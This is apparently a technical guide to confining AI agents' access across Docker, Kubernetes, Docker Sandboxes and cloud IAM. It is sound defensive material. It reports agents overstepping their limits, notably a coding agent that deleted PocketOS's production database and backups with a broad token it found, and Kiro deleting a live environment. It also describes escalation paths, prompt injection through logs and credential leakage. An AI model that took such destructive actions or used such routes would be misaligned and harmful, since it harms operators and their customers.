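Docker Desktop runs the engine inside a virtual machine on a developer's computer. Its business edition includes Enhanced Container Isolation, which by default blocks sharing the socket with any container. Administrators can make exceptions for particular images. Docker Desktop compares an image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the digest of the approved image, so that a hostile image can't qualify for an exception by using a trusted name.

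The administrator can also set an allowlist or a denylist for the commands those containers send through the socket. For instance, a container could be allowed to list other containers but not to upload images. This is easier to manage than a hand-written proxy, and it comes from the engine's maker.

Docker's *Enhanced Container Isolation limitations* describes what the controls can't do. One command list applies to every container that has access to the socket, so a build tool and an agent get the same commands even if the agent needs only two. The lists don't yet support several groups of commands, including those of Compose, the tool that starts a project's containers together. On Windows, the controls are weaker if Docker Desktop uses the WSL 2 system, because the computer's user can change the engine's settings from outside the containers. Docker recommends the Hyper-V system where security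 matters most.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-10657* (2025) describes a bug that made Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignore the command list, so a container with the socket could send any command. It affected only organisations that had set up a list, and only containers to which the administrator had given the socket. Docker fixed it in version 4.47.0 in September 2025. An administrator could have found the bug only by trying to send a forbidden command, because the settings themselves were correct. Operators can run this test after each update.

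A month earlier, Docker had fixed CVE-2025-9074 in version 4.44.3. The flaw let a malicious container reach the engine even if the socket had not been shared with it. Enhanced Container Isolation did not prevent this because its rules governed socket sharing, and the flaw allowed access by another path.

An operator can avoid sharing the developer's engine altogether by giving each agent a private one, as Docker Sandboxes does.

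### The same problem across many machines

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and each unit of work is a pod, which holds one or more containers. A client normally sends a description of what should run to a central program, the API server, instead of contacting the nodes. Other parts of Kubernetes then start or stop pods to match. Someone with full rights over this API can run software on every node and read the data of every application.

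Kubernetes has much finer controls than the Docker socket. The API server identifies the caller, checks whether that caller may make this type of request, and can then examine the request's contents. An operator can give an agent useful access without giving it control of the whole cluster, but must configure many details correctly.

**Service accounts.** Programs use the API under service accounts. A program proves its identity with a token, a piece of text that the API server can verify. *FM4*, a guide to excessive privileges in Kubernetes, warns about two defaults. First, pods that don't specify a service account all share the default one in their namespace. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named division of the cluster, unrelated to Linux namespaces.) Second, Kubernetes automatically places the account's token inside the pod, even if the program there never contacts the API.

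An agent that runs in a pod can start out with authority that nobody chose to give it. Operators can prevent this by creating a service account for that agent alone and turning off the automatic service account token in pods that don't need one. The Kubernetes project advises against assigning powerful service accounts to pods if operators can avoid it. When a pod needs such an account, the project recommends limiting the number of nodes that run these pods and keeping untrusted programs off those nodes, because a program that escapes from its container may take over the authority of other pods on the same node.

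Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes RBAC as a key way to limit users and programs to the access their work requires. A role lists types of object, such as pods, and the actions its holder may take on them, such as reading or deleting. A separate object called a binding gives the role to a user or service account, either in one namespace or across the cluster.

Roles can only add permissions. If one role lets an agent delete pods, no other role can take that right away. A binding that gives broad permissions to every service account in the agent's namespace also gives them to the agent, however narrow its own role is. In the notation used earlier, the set of possible effects E is the union of everything the agent's roles allow, so an operator has to look at all the bindings together to check that E ⊆ P.

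Some permissions let their holder obtain others. Kubernetes normally prevents users from granting rights they don't have, but two permissions lift this restriction. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* lists both as common escalation risks, along with the rights to create certain storage volumes and to request certificates. An agent that only diagnoses faults doesn't need any of these permissions.

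### Permissions that look like reading

The best-known way an agent with read-only roles can do harm is by reading secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords, tokens and keys. The agent can use these credentials to log in elsewhere, perhaps with permission to make changes, so a read-only role that covers secrets is as dangerous as the most powerful credential it exposes. Spectral's *Minimize access to secrets (RBAC)* points out that stored credentials can give access to both the cluster and outside services.

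The names of the actions can mislead too. Kubernetes distinguishes between getting one object, listing all objects of a type and watching them for changes. Listing returns the full contents of the objects, not just their names as the word suggests, and the updates sent to a watching client also include the full contents. Spectral recommends removing all three rights over secrets where possible.

Permission to reach a node's own management service through the API server looks like a way to read the node's status, but Aqua Security found that it can also let its holder run commands in containers. Aqua Security advises great care over who has this permission, including anyone who gets it through a wildcard, a rule that covers every type of object at once. Wildcards are risky for read-only roles in general because they include secrets and any object types added to the cluster later.

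Ordinary objects may also hold secrets. *FM4* lists writing passwords directly into a pod's description as a common mistake. An agent that can read pods can read those passwords, even if its role excludes every secret object. The access rules can't detect them because the rules apply to types of object, not their contents. The operator has to find and move such passwords before the agent gets access.

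### Admission checks

Roles are also too coarse to control some write requests. A role can let an agent create pods, but it can't stop those pods from running as root or accessing the host's files. Admission checks can enforce these limits. They examine the contents of a request after the role-based rules have allowed it and before Kubernetes stores the result, and they can reject or change the request.

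The strictest of Kubernetes' pod security standards, called Restricted, blocks pods that run as root or share the host's folders. An operator who applies it to a namespace can let an agent start test databases there without the main danger of the Docker socket. The agent could still use a lot of processing power unless the operator also set a quota, and a pod it creates might be able to use other secrets and service accounts in the namespace. The namespace should therefore not contain production credentials or powerful accounts.

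Admission checks cover requests that create, change or delete objects, but not requests that read them, so no admission rule can stop an agent from reading secrets that its role exposes. The operator must also deny the agent the right to edit the checks or the namespace settings that determine which checks apply. Otherwise, the arrangement fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

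### A role for a diagnostic agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to find out why programs fail in its test cluster. The operator creates a service account for the agent and binds it to one role in a single namespace, with these rules:

| Request | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read pods and their status | Yes | Shows which containers fail and how often they restart |
| Read events | Yes | Shows why Kubernetes stopped or could not start a pod |
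| Read deployments, which describe how many pods should run and with what settings | Yes | Lets the agent compare the intended state with the real one |
| Read container logs | Yes, if the namespace has only test data | Shows the program's own error messages |
| Get, list or watch secrets | No | Would give the agent other accounts' credentials |
| Run commands in a container or open a connection to it | No | Would give the agent the container's authority |
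| Create, change or delete anything | No | A person applies the repair |
| Reach nodes, roles or bindings | No | Could lead to wider rights, and few faults require it |

The role names each type of object and uses no wildcards. The operator also checks that the service account has no other bindings. If the cluster runs on a cloud provider, the account may also have a separate cloud role, which the Kubernetes role doesn't limit.

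With this role, the agent could investigate a payment service that restarts every few minutes. It reads the pod's status and finds that Kubernetes stopped the container for exceeding the 256-megabyte memory limit set in the deployment. It also finds in the log that the program was loading a large product list just before each restart. The agent reports this and suggests a higher limit or a smaller list, and a developer makes the change.

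The agent couldn't diagnose some other faults on its own. If the service failed because of a wrong database password, the log might record a refused login, but the agent couldn't compare the stored password with the correct one or try a connection from inside the container. It would have to ask a developer to do these checks, which would take a few minutes in a test cluster and possibly much longer during a failure at night.

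The logs remain the weakest point. Programs may write customer details or passwords into them, and a stranger can attempt a prompt injection by getting text into a log, for example through a web form. An agent with this role that followed the injected instructions could not change anything in the cluster, but it could pass on what it had read if its other tools let it send messages or open web pages.

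## Docker Sandboxes: a private container engine and a credential broker

A filter on the Docker socket has to recognise every dangerous request. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, avoids that problem by giving each agent a small virtual machine with its own container engine. The agent can send that engine any request. On the ordinary socket, asking to share the machine's whole disk with a new container would amount to getting root on the developer's computer. In a sandbox, the same request gives the agent the disk of a virtual machine that the developer can delete.

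The agent still has to work on the developer's files, download packages and call services that require a key. Each of these tasks needs a connection out of the virtual machine, and most of the product's difficulties come from those connections.

### A virtual machine the agent can break

Docker chose a microVM, a virtual machine stripped down to start in seconds, over an ordinary container. A post on Docker's blog explains that running a second engine inside a container requires giving the container extra privileges or sharing the host's socket, and either weakens the isolation. The post quotes Docker's documentation, which says that containers "can't safely isolate something that needs its own Docker daemon".

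Each microVM has its own Linux kernel, so the agent can't see the host's processes. The agent can become root inside the microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* states that Docker relies for protection on the hypervisor, the software that separates a virtual machine from its host, rather than on limiting privileges inside the microVM.

Whatever the agent installs stays in the sandbox until the developer removes it. A harmful package installed during one task will still be there for the next. Creating a new sandbox avoids this but takes time. Sandboxes also don't share container images, so several of them can fill a disk quickly.

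Docker's *Architecture* says that sandboxes accept this overhead in return for "complete isolation", but Docker's own security pages list enough exceptions to contradict that claim. The boundary has also had flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported one that exposed files outside the shared folder on Mac hosts. Docker fixed it in version 0.42.0, and nobody had reported an attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) records another, rated medium, that left a host folder writable even though the operator had shared it as read-only.

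### The shared workspace

The developer chooses how much of a project the agent receives:

| Mode | What the agent can read | What it can change on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | The project folder | Any file in that folder, immediately |
| Clone mode | The whole repository folder, including files that Git does not track | Nothing in the repository; the developer fetches the agent's commits |
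| No workspace | No project files from the host | No project files |

The usual command for starting a sandbox mounts the current folder directly. Docker says that in this mode there is "no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem". Some files in the folder run automatically when the developer builds the project, commits a change or opens the editor. If an agent has altered one of these files, its changes run on the host with the developer's authority. The virtual machine can't prevent this, because the developer's own tools start the code.

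Docker therefore advises developers to review the files before use, as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. Git's list of changes leaves out some of the files that matter, so developers have to check those separately.

Clone mode is safer because the agent works on a private copy and the developer decides which of its commits to accept. However, the agent can still read the original repository, including any password files the developer has told Git to ignore. Docker recommends keeping such files elsewhere.

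Until November 2026, developers fetched the agent's commits through a local port with no authentication, much like the debugging ports in Chrome and Node.js. In version 0.54.0, Docker replaced the port with a socket that only the developer's account can use (Docker, 2026). Developers can still turn on the old port for Git clients that need it, but this exposes the repository to other accounts on the computer.

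### Network rules

A proxy on the host handles the sandbox's outgoing web, download and remote login traffic. Docker's *Default security posture* says the proxy blocks every destination unless a rule allows it. Sandboxes can't contact each other directly. A developer can add rules, and a company can set rules that override the developer's.

The product comes with a list of allowed destinations, so a new user gets a looser limit than "blocked by default" suggests. Docker acknowledges that this list contains broad wildcards, including one for Google's APIs that covers many services unrelated to AI. Docker suggests that users review the list and delete what they don't need. Collabnix, a community site, describes three presets: one allows everything, one allows common development sites, and one blocks everything the user has not approved.

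The rules also apply to destinations, not to what the agent sends. An older Docker page warns that data can be taken out through a large site that hosts content from many users. An agent that can read confidential code and reach such a site could therefore leak the code without breaking a rule. Before version 0.33.0, the rules also missed one kind of traffic, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12039*.

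Some operators start with a short list of allowed sites and extend it. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* tells staff to check the log when the proxy blocks a site and to allow the site only if the project needs it. The university calls Docker Sandboxes its "current experimental answer" for coding agents.

### How the broker adds a key

Most coding agents need a key for their model provider, and many also need one for GitHub. If the developer copied these keys into the sandbox, the agent or any package it installed could read them and send them elsewhere.

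Docker Sandboxes uses a credential broker, a component outside the agent's environment that holds secrets and adds them only to approved requests. The host's proxy does this job as well as enforcing the network rules. Docker's *Manage credentials* and the architecture page describe the process:

1. The developer stores the real key on the host, normally in the operating system's password store.
2. The agent prepares a request with a placeholder where the key should be.
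3. The proxy checks that the network rules allow the destination.
4. If the destination is one that should receive this key, and the connection is encrypted, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key.
5. The reply goes back to the agent, and the key stays on the host.

When an agent opens a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) on GitHub, GitHub receives the developer's real token, but the agent only ever has the placeholder. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal its key therefore gets a useless piece of text.

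Raw credential values normally stay outside the VM, but Docker's statement that they "never enter the VM" has exceptions. For services that issue tokens through a sign-in page, an agent's configuration can have the real token delivered into the sandbox. A service may also repeat a secret in its reply, for example in an error message. The proxy looks for secrets that the developer has defined by hand and masks them, but Docker says this can't guarantee that they stay hidden.

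Keys have also entered the sandbox without going through the broker. In July 2026, Docker Sandboxes introduced remote login sessions that copied keys from the developer's environment into the sandbox by default. The broker was working correctly but did not control these connections. Docker stopped the copying five days later, in version 0.37.1 (Docker, 2026).

Even a faultless broker doesn't limit what the agent does with a key at an approved destination. Suppose a developer's GitHub token can change twenty repositories and the agent is working on one of them. The agent can't open the developer's local copies of the other nineteen, but it can change those repositories on GitHub. To prevent that, the developer has to create a token for a single repository. Docker's settings can restrict a stored key to one sandbox, but by default every sandbox on the computer can use it.

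### Logins, skills and tools outside the sandbox

**Login and signing keys.** Developers often use an SSH agent, a small program unrelated to AI that holds the keys for remote logins. Docker Sandboxes forwards a connection to it by default, although configurations in the newest format have to request it. The keys stay on the host, but Docker says that any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to log in or sign data. A coding agent could therefore log in to a server as the developer, if the network rules allow the connection, or sign a commit that colleagues would believe the developer made. As with the broker, processes in the sandbox can use the credentials but can't copy them. Developers who don't need the forwarding can turn it off.

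**Shared skills.** A skill is a set of instructions or scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Docker Sandboxes can keep skills in one folder on the host and share it among sandboxes. At first, sandboxes could write to this folder by default. Docker now documents the default as read-only, though a diagram on its security page still shows the older default.

Read-only access to the shared skills folder doesn't fully protect a sandbox, because another sandbox with write access can change a skill that both use. An injected instruction could then spread from one project to another. Docker accepts that sandboxes sharing the folder are within the same trust boundary, so the least secure one limits how well they are isolated from each other.

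**MCP servers.** An agent in a sandbox can use MCP servers that the developer has registered on the host. These servers run outside the virtual machine with the host's permissions, and any containers they start use the host's Docker engine. Registering a server with a tool that runs arbitrary commands therefore gives the agent much of the access that the sandbox removed. Docker tells users to treat local servers as trusted parts of the host. Companies can restrict which servers and tools agents may use, but the gateway that passes on the agent's tool calls enforces those rules, and they don't confine the server itself.

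Version 0.53.0 added a similar connection for browsers, which is off by default. If the developer enables it, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use a browser extension on the host from inside the sandbox. The agent can then reach the accounts signed in to that browser, however well the virtual machine is isolated.

Docker documents all of these connections, and developers can switch most of them off. The microVM keeps the agent away from the host's engine and from folders that nobody has shared, which is an improvement on a shared socket. "Complete isolation" would accurately describe only a sandbox with no workspace, keys, forwarded logins, shared skills or network access, and few people could work in one.

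### CVE-2026-136998: an approval the broker did not enforce

A developer can start an agent from a kit, a packaged configuration that lists the software to install, the sites the agent needs and the keys it uses. Docker supplies some kits, and third parties publish others. When a third-party kit needs a key, Docker Sandboxes asks the developer to approve both the service and the destinations that may receive the key.

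On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy disclosed in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that this approval did not restrict the broker. Once a developer had approved a kit, a later version of that kit could make the broker send the real key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw the same day in version 0.55.0.

In its text for the official vulnerability record, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), Docker states that the product "recorded approved credential destinations but did not enforce them" for third-party kits. Docker classifies the mistake as incorrect authorization. An attack could succeed only if the developer had already approved the service and then started the altered kit.

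The flaw resembles the one in Docker's authorization plugins, where the daemon could call a plugin for a decision without passing it the request body. In both cases a check ran but did not use the information it needed, and here that information was already on the developer's computer.

Docker had introduced the flaw with the approval system on 15 September, in version 0.43.0, and it affected every version from then until 0.55.0 on macOS, Windows and Linux. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reported that thirteen built-in integrations, including those for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, shared the faulty code. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic one, with a dummy key. Nobody had reported a real attack by 1 December. It is unclear whether Docker's cloud sandboxes, which store secrets separately, ever had the same fault.

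Docker rates the severity as medium, at 5.6 out of 10 on version 4.0 of CVSS, the usual scoring system. Kennedy scores it 6.9 on that version, also medium, and 8.2 on the older version 3.1, which counts as high. Kennedy lowered an initial score of 9.3 because the attack depends on a file the developer downloads, not on a service the attacker can reach over the network. Kennedy's current score is higher than Docker's because it counts harm to the account behind the stolen key. That harm is the main concern for a developer deciding how quickly to update, so Kennedy's score is the more useful guide.

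Some protections worked. The approval prompt defaulted to refusal, and a kit could not impersonate a built-in agent. But the log recorded only that a connection was allowed, not that the proxy had added a key to it. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to update, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. Because the log omits the proxy's use of keys, a developer who ran a third-party kit during those eleven weeks has good reason to replace them even without seeing suspicious activity.

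The repaired broker uses credentials only for destinations the developer approved. According to Docker's current documentation, it keeps separate lists for stored keys and for tokens from a sign-in page, so approval of one doesn't cover the other. If a kit asks for additional destinations, the developer gets a new prompt. An approval that names no destination counts as missing. If approval is missing in an unattended run, the sandbox starts without the key because nobody can answer a prompt.

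### Trusting the broker instead of the agent

With an ordinary Docker socket, a careful operator has to judge the agent's requests one at a time. A sandbox removes most of that work, because the agent can delete its database, reinstall its tools or start fifty containers without prompts that the operator would soon approve by reflex. But the operator has to trust the hypervisor, the proxy, the broker and the record of approvals. All four are outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit them directly, unlike a settings file in its own folder.

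They are harder to trust on Anderson's third condition, which requires a monitor to be small enough to verify. Docker issued at least five stable versions in November 2026 alone, and several of them tightened the rules on folders, kits or keys. Version 0.51.0, for example, stopped the broker from inserting manually defined secrets that had no named destination. Kennedy reported a similar mistake four weeks later. The repairs show that people are looking for faults and that Docker fixes them promptly. But with so many changes, a review of the broker in October would have been out of date by December.

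Approving a third-party kit also means relying on its publisher, who can change the software later. Docker limits this risk by accepting kits only from its own registry, Docker Hub, unless someone adds other sources. Publishers can also sign their kits, and operators can require signatures, which confirm who published an update but not that it is harmless.

The arrangement works well for many programming tasks. For example, a developer who wants an agent to move a web shop to a newer database can pick clone mode, switch off the forwarded logins and shared skills, shorten the list of allowed sites, and supply only a key for the model that is restricted to this sandbox. The agent can then break the test database as often as it needs to. The developer reviews the commits before running them and accepts that the agent could send the shop's code to any site left on the list.

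The sandbox offers much less protection if the same agent also has to update the live shop. The update happens on the shop's servers, which the virtual machine doesn't control, and the credential the developer supplies determines how much the agent can change.

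## Cloud APIs and the credentials an agent inherits

A live web shop usually runs on rented machines, which its owner manages through a cloud API, a control protocol for a whole account. A client sends a request over the internet to create a server, copy a database or delete a disk, and the provider carries it out in its own data centre. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, runs an MCP server that lets an agent call more than 15,000 APIs, according to a post on AWS's security blog.

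Unlike Chrome's debugging port or the Docker socket, a cloud API identifies every caller and can refuse individual requests. Agents have still deleted live systems through these APIs because the credentials they used allowed it.

### Identities, roles and tokens

A cloud provider keeps a record, called an identity, for each person or program that may use an account. Policies list the actions an identity may take, the resources it may act on, and sometimes conditions such as the time of day. AWS's *Identity and access management for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines what the caller may do.

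A role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily. A nightly backup program might take on a role that can only copy databases. The provider issues the program a temporary credential, such as a token, and checks the role's policies at each request. AWS denies every request by default, so an action goes ahead only if a policy allows it.

An agent on a developer's laptop usually gets its credentials from the developer's settings. AWS warns in a post on securing agents that developers often give them an administrator's credentials, a shared team role or even a production role. Those roles are broad because their designers relied on a person to use them carefully.

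Programs on cloud machines commonly get their credentials from a metadata service, which the provider makes available to each machine:

1. The operator assigns a role to the machine.
2. A program on the machine asks the metadata service for a credential.
3. The service returns a temporary credential for that role, and issues a new one when the program needs it.
4. The program uses the credential in its requests to the cloud API.

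Software libraries usually handle these steps. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* describes a library that detects which Google service a program is running on and obtains a Google-signed token.

Getting a role's credential from the metadata service is safer than keeping a password in a file, because the developer has no long-lived secret to store or replace. But it is also a form of ambient authority, because any program running on the machine, including an agent, can request the credential unless the operator restricts the metadata service. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that agents hosted on cloud machines run with the permissions of the execution role, which the operator chose for the hosting service. An operator can block the agent's access to the metadata service or give the machine a role with very few permissions.

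### What a sandbox around files leaves open

A sandbox doesn't limit what a cloud provider does at an agent's request, just as Docker Sandboxes doesn't stop an agent inside it from updating a live shop. Network rules help little, because harmless and harmful requests may go to the same address. The permissions of the agent's role therefore set the limit on what it can do in the account.

Some permissions give an agent more authority than their names suggest. An agent that can create machines can run software outside its sandbox, and that software may receive the new machine's role. Permission to read stored secrets carries the same risk as in Kubernetes. An agent that can change permissions may be able to remove the limits on itself. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* lists this among common mistakes and recommends a fixed ceiling on every agent's role.

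AWS's security post advises operators to assume that an agent could use every permission it has, and to ask how much damage it could do outside its intended job as well as what the job requires. Two of the post's examples involve no attacker. In one, an agent that cleans up temporary files mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it. In the other, an agent looking for savings wrongly concludes that nobody uses certain files.

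### Two agents that deleted live systems

In December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their cloud costs was down for 13 hours in one region. The Decoder summarised a Financial Times report that blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) added that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it deploys changes. But according to people familiar with the incident, it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error had given it broader access than intended.

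Amazon disputes the cause. In a public reply in February 2026, it attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It also said that the interruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon agent, and quoted a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event is entirely false.

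In both accounts of the December outage, the role allowed too much. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But the role doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete it as a repair, and a second person reviewing the plan might well have objected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests it also saw the missing review as part of the problem.

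In the second case, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the database.

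PocketOS rented its database from Railway, a cloud hosting company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem and used a long-lived token it found on the user's machine. That token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab admits that the choice wasn't obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

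Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, while the API carried them out immediately. Immediate deletion suited the API's original users, who mostly ran scripts. A script deletes a database only if someone wrote that step into it, but an agent can decide to delete one while it works.

In Hackread's summary, Crane says the incident exposed major security flaws at Railway. Railway's Abdelwahab stresses that the company had already built many protections and that the agent "skipped past them" by using an older part of the API. Both points are fair, since an operator can't count on an agent to choose the protected route when its token also works on an unprotected one.

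Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and quoted Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

A delay is a good safeguard because it works even if the token is too broad and nobody is watching the agent, but it can't undo the disclosure of a password or a customer list. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose the projects a client can reach. The server's fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do through it, but the agent can still misuse those tools or use a forgotten token on the same machine. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in arguing that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

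### Default roles for hosted agents

Developers who run agents on a provider's hosting service often let a setup tool create the agent's role. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that AWS's setup tool gave hosted agents overly broad default roles, which let each agent access other agents' resources in the same account.

AWS agreed that the roles did not follow least privilege and responded by adding a warning to its documentation. It told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". By the middle of the year, AWS described the policies created by its command-line tool as designed for development and testing and unsuitable for production. AWS's current guide, *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, says that no single narrow policy fits every project, because projects use different resources. It tells developers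 to write their own policies before putting an agent into production.

AWS also advises that an agent's execution role should have no more privileges than the people or programs that can call the agent. This addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem. An employee who can't read the payroll may be able to get the figures by questioning an agent that can, but not if the agent's access is no wider than the employee's.

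Despite these warnings, AWS has made automatic roles more common. In August, AWS (2026) launched role manager, which creates roles while people set up other services. *Create roles automatically with role manager* explains that a role for a defined task, such as forwarding a message, gets only the permissions that task needs. A role for a customer's own code gets broad access because AWS can't predict what the code will do.

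AWS says the role for a function that runs a customer's code can use AWS services generally but can't manage identities and permissions, the organisation or the account's settings. This removes one of the most dangerous powers, but the role may still be able to delete a lot of data. AWS tells customers to turn role manager off and narrow its roles before going live. Role manager is off by default in most accounts but on in those created through a new, simplified sign-up. Customers with those accounts have to activate advanced features before they can turn it off.

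AWS has a tool that analyzes which permissions a role has used and suggests a smaller set. It works well for a program that does the same thing every night, but is less reliable for an agent, which may do next week's job by a different method and need a permission it has never used. AWS's least-privilege guide warns against the usual reaction to a failed request, which is to add permissions without checking whether the agent should have made the request.

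Google starts hosted agents with less access. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says that a new agent with its own identity can use a model and its own logs, memory and sandboxes, and that operators then add access to other resources. Developers do more work upfront, but they are less likely to leave an agent with permissions that nobody considered.

### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

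Suppose a bookshop wants an agent to write a weekly report about the shop's files in cloud storage. The operator first gives the agent its own identity, so that if something goes wrong, the operator can withdraw the agent's access without locking out a colleague or stopping another program.

Google Cloud can create such an identity for each agent it hosts. Hemrajani, in *What's new in IAM*, describes it as a new type, distinct from human identities and ordinary service accounts. Google's guide suggests that operators grant common permissions, such as writing logs, to all agents in a project and grant access to data one agent at a time. Operators can also set an access boundary, which limits the resources an agent can reach regardless of its other permissions. Hemrajani listed this feature as a preview when Google announced it at its 2026 conference. Policies that require a person's approval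 for sensitive actions were not yet available.

The bookshop's agent also needs credentials that expire. AWS recommends a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes. Google Cloud issues certificates that last 24 hours, but by default it ties an agent's tokens to the environment where the agent runs, so a thief can't use a copied token elsewhere. Operators can switch this protection off if agents need to share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

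These measures limit theft better than they limit an agent's mistakes. An agent can make thousands of requests in seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Short-lived tokens might still have prevented that deletion, because an old token on the user's machine would have expired before the agent found it.

### Session policies and the intersection rule

The operator can restrict what the agent may do in each session. A session policy is a policy that a program supplies when it requests temporary credentials for a role. A permission boundary is a limit that an administrator sets on the role itself, and it still applies if someone later adds permissions to the role. Neither can grant permissions. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* states that a session gets only the permissions that appear in both the role's policy and the session policy, and that an explicit denial in any policy overrides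 permission.

In general, effective permissions are the intersection of the applicable policies minus explicit denials. If R is the set of actions the role allows, S the set in the session policy, B the set within the permission boundary and D the set of denied actions, the effective set E is:

E = (R ∩ S ∩ B) \ D

The backslash means "without". If the operator has set no boundary, B drops out of the formula. Companies can also set limits for all their accounts at once, and those limits enter the intersection in the same way.

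The bookshop's role permits 40 actions, because the shop uses it for several storage and maintenance jobs. For the weekly report, the session policy permits five, and there is no permission boundary. One explicit denial applies:

| Action | In the role? | In the session policy? | Explicitly denied? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List folders | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Read files | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
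| Write files | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Delete files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read billing figures | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| The role's 36 other actions | Yes | No | No | Refused |

Four actions are in both policies, but one is denied, so the agent can perform three. The agent can't read the billing figures, even though the session policy allows it, because the role doesn't have that permission. To include costs in the report, the operator has to add the permission to the role.

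This makes AWS permissions easier to restrict than Kubernetes roles, which can only add rights. But a storage folder can have its own policy that names who may use it, and within one account, permission from either that policy or the identity's own is enough. Whether a session policy limits access granted by the folder's policy depends on whether the folder's policy names the role or the particular session. The operator therefore has to check the policies on the shop's folders as well as those on the agent.

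The operator also has to decide which program requests the session. A company that builds its own agent can have the agent's code request a new session for each tool, with only the permissions that tool needs. But if the agent can still use the original, broader credential, it can ignore the narrower one. AWS suggests giving a hosted agent's execution role only basic permissions, such as writing logs, and having tools use narrower sessions for everything else. A credential broker like the one in Docker Sandboxes offers stronger protection.

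With a ready-made coding agent, developers generally can't add a session policy to each call, so they have to choose a narrow role beforehand. The company can cap that role's permissions with a permissions boundary. The boundary works best on a role created for the agent, because if a developer lends the agent their own role, the boundary restricts the developer too.

### Marking and recording an agent's requests

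Operators sometimes want to let a developer delete files by hand but stop the developer's agent from deleting them, even though both use the same role. AWS supports this by marking every request that passes through an AWS-managed MCP server. A policy can then deny deletion only for marked requests. Callers can't forge the marker, since AWS adds it inside its own service. A company that runs its own MCP server has to write code that labels the session and trust that nobody has altered the server.

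AWS acknowledges that a request carries no marker if the agent contacts a cloud service directly instead of through the MCP server. If the bookshop's policy denied deletion only for marked requests, the agent could still delete through direct requests in the same session, so it would have four actions instead of three. Leaving deletion out of the session policy is safer because that limit applies to every request the session makes. AWS also recommends removing general-purpose tools from agents that need only the MCP server.

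Rules that block agents can also become outdated. Some companies had blocked agents by denying an earlier set of permissions for the AWS MCP Server. According to AWS's troubleshooting guide, those denials no longer have any effect, and customers have to rewrite them using the markers. An operator who missed the change could discover it by attempting a forbidden action after each update, the same test as for Docker Desktop's command lists.

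Policies can include other conditions, such as the region, the time or the network a request comes from. For the bookshop, the operator could limit the session to the region where the shop keeps its files. The list of three actions would stay the same, but a credential that was stolen or used by mistake wouldn't work in the company's other regions.

Finally, the operator needs a record of what the agent did. The provider writes this log outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't edit it directly. Google Cloud's logs list both the agent and the user when the agent acts on someone's behalf, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. AWS's log marks requests that came through its MCP servers, but it classes them as data events, which AWS records only if the customer turns on logging for them.

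An agent with administrator rights might still be able to switch off or delete the log. The operator should therefore deny the agent those rights, and preferably send a copy of the log to a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. A log can trigger an alarm and help people find out which credential the agent used, but it can't prevent a deletion.

### How modest credentials add up

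The intersection rule limits the permissions of one session, but an agent that holds several credentials has the permissions of all of them. It can also use what it obtains with one credential in a request with another. Hartman argues in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that each credential can follow least privilege while the agent's total access goes far beyond what anyone designed for a single account.

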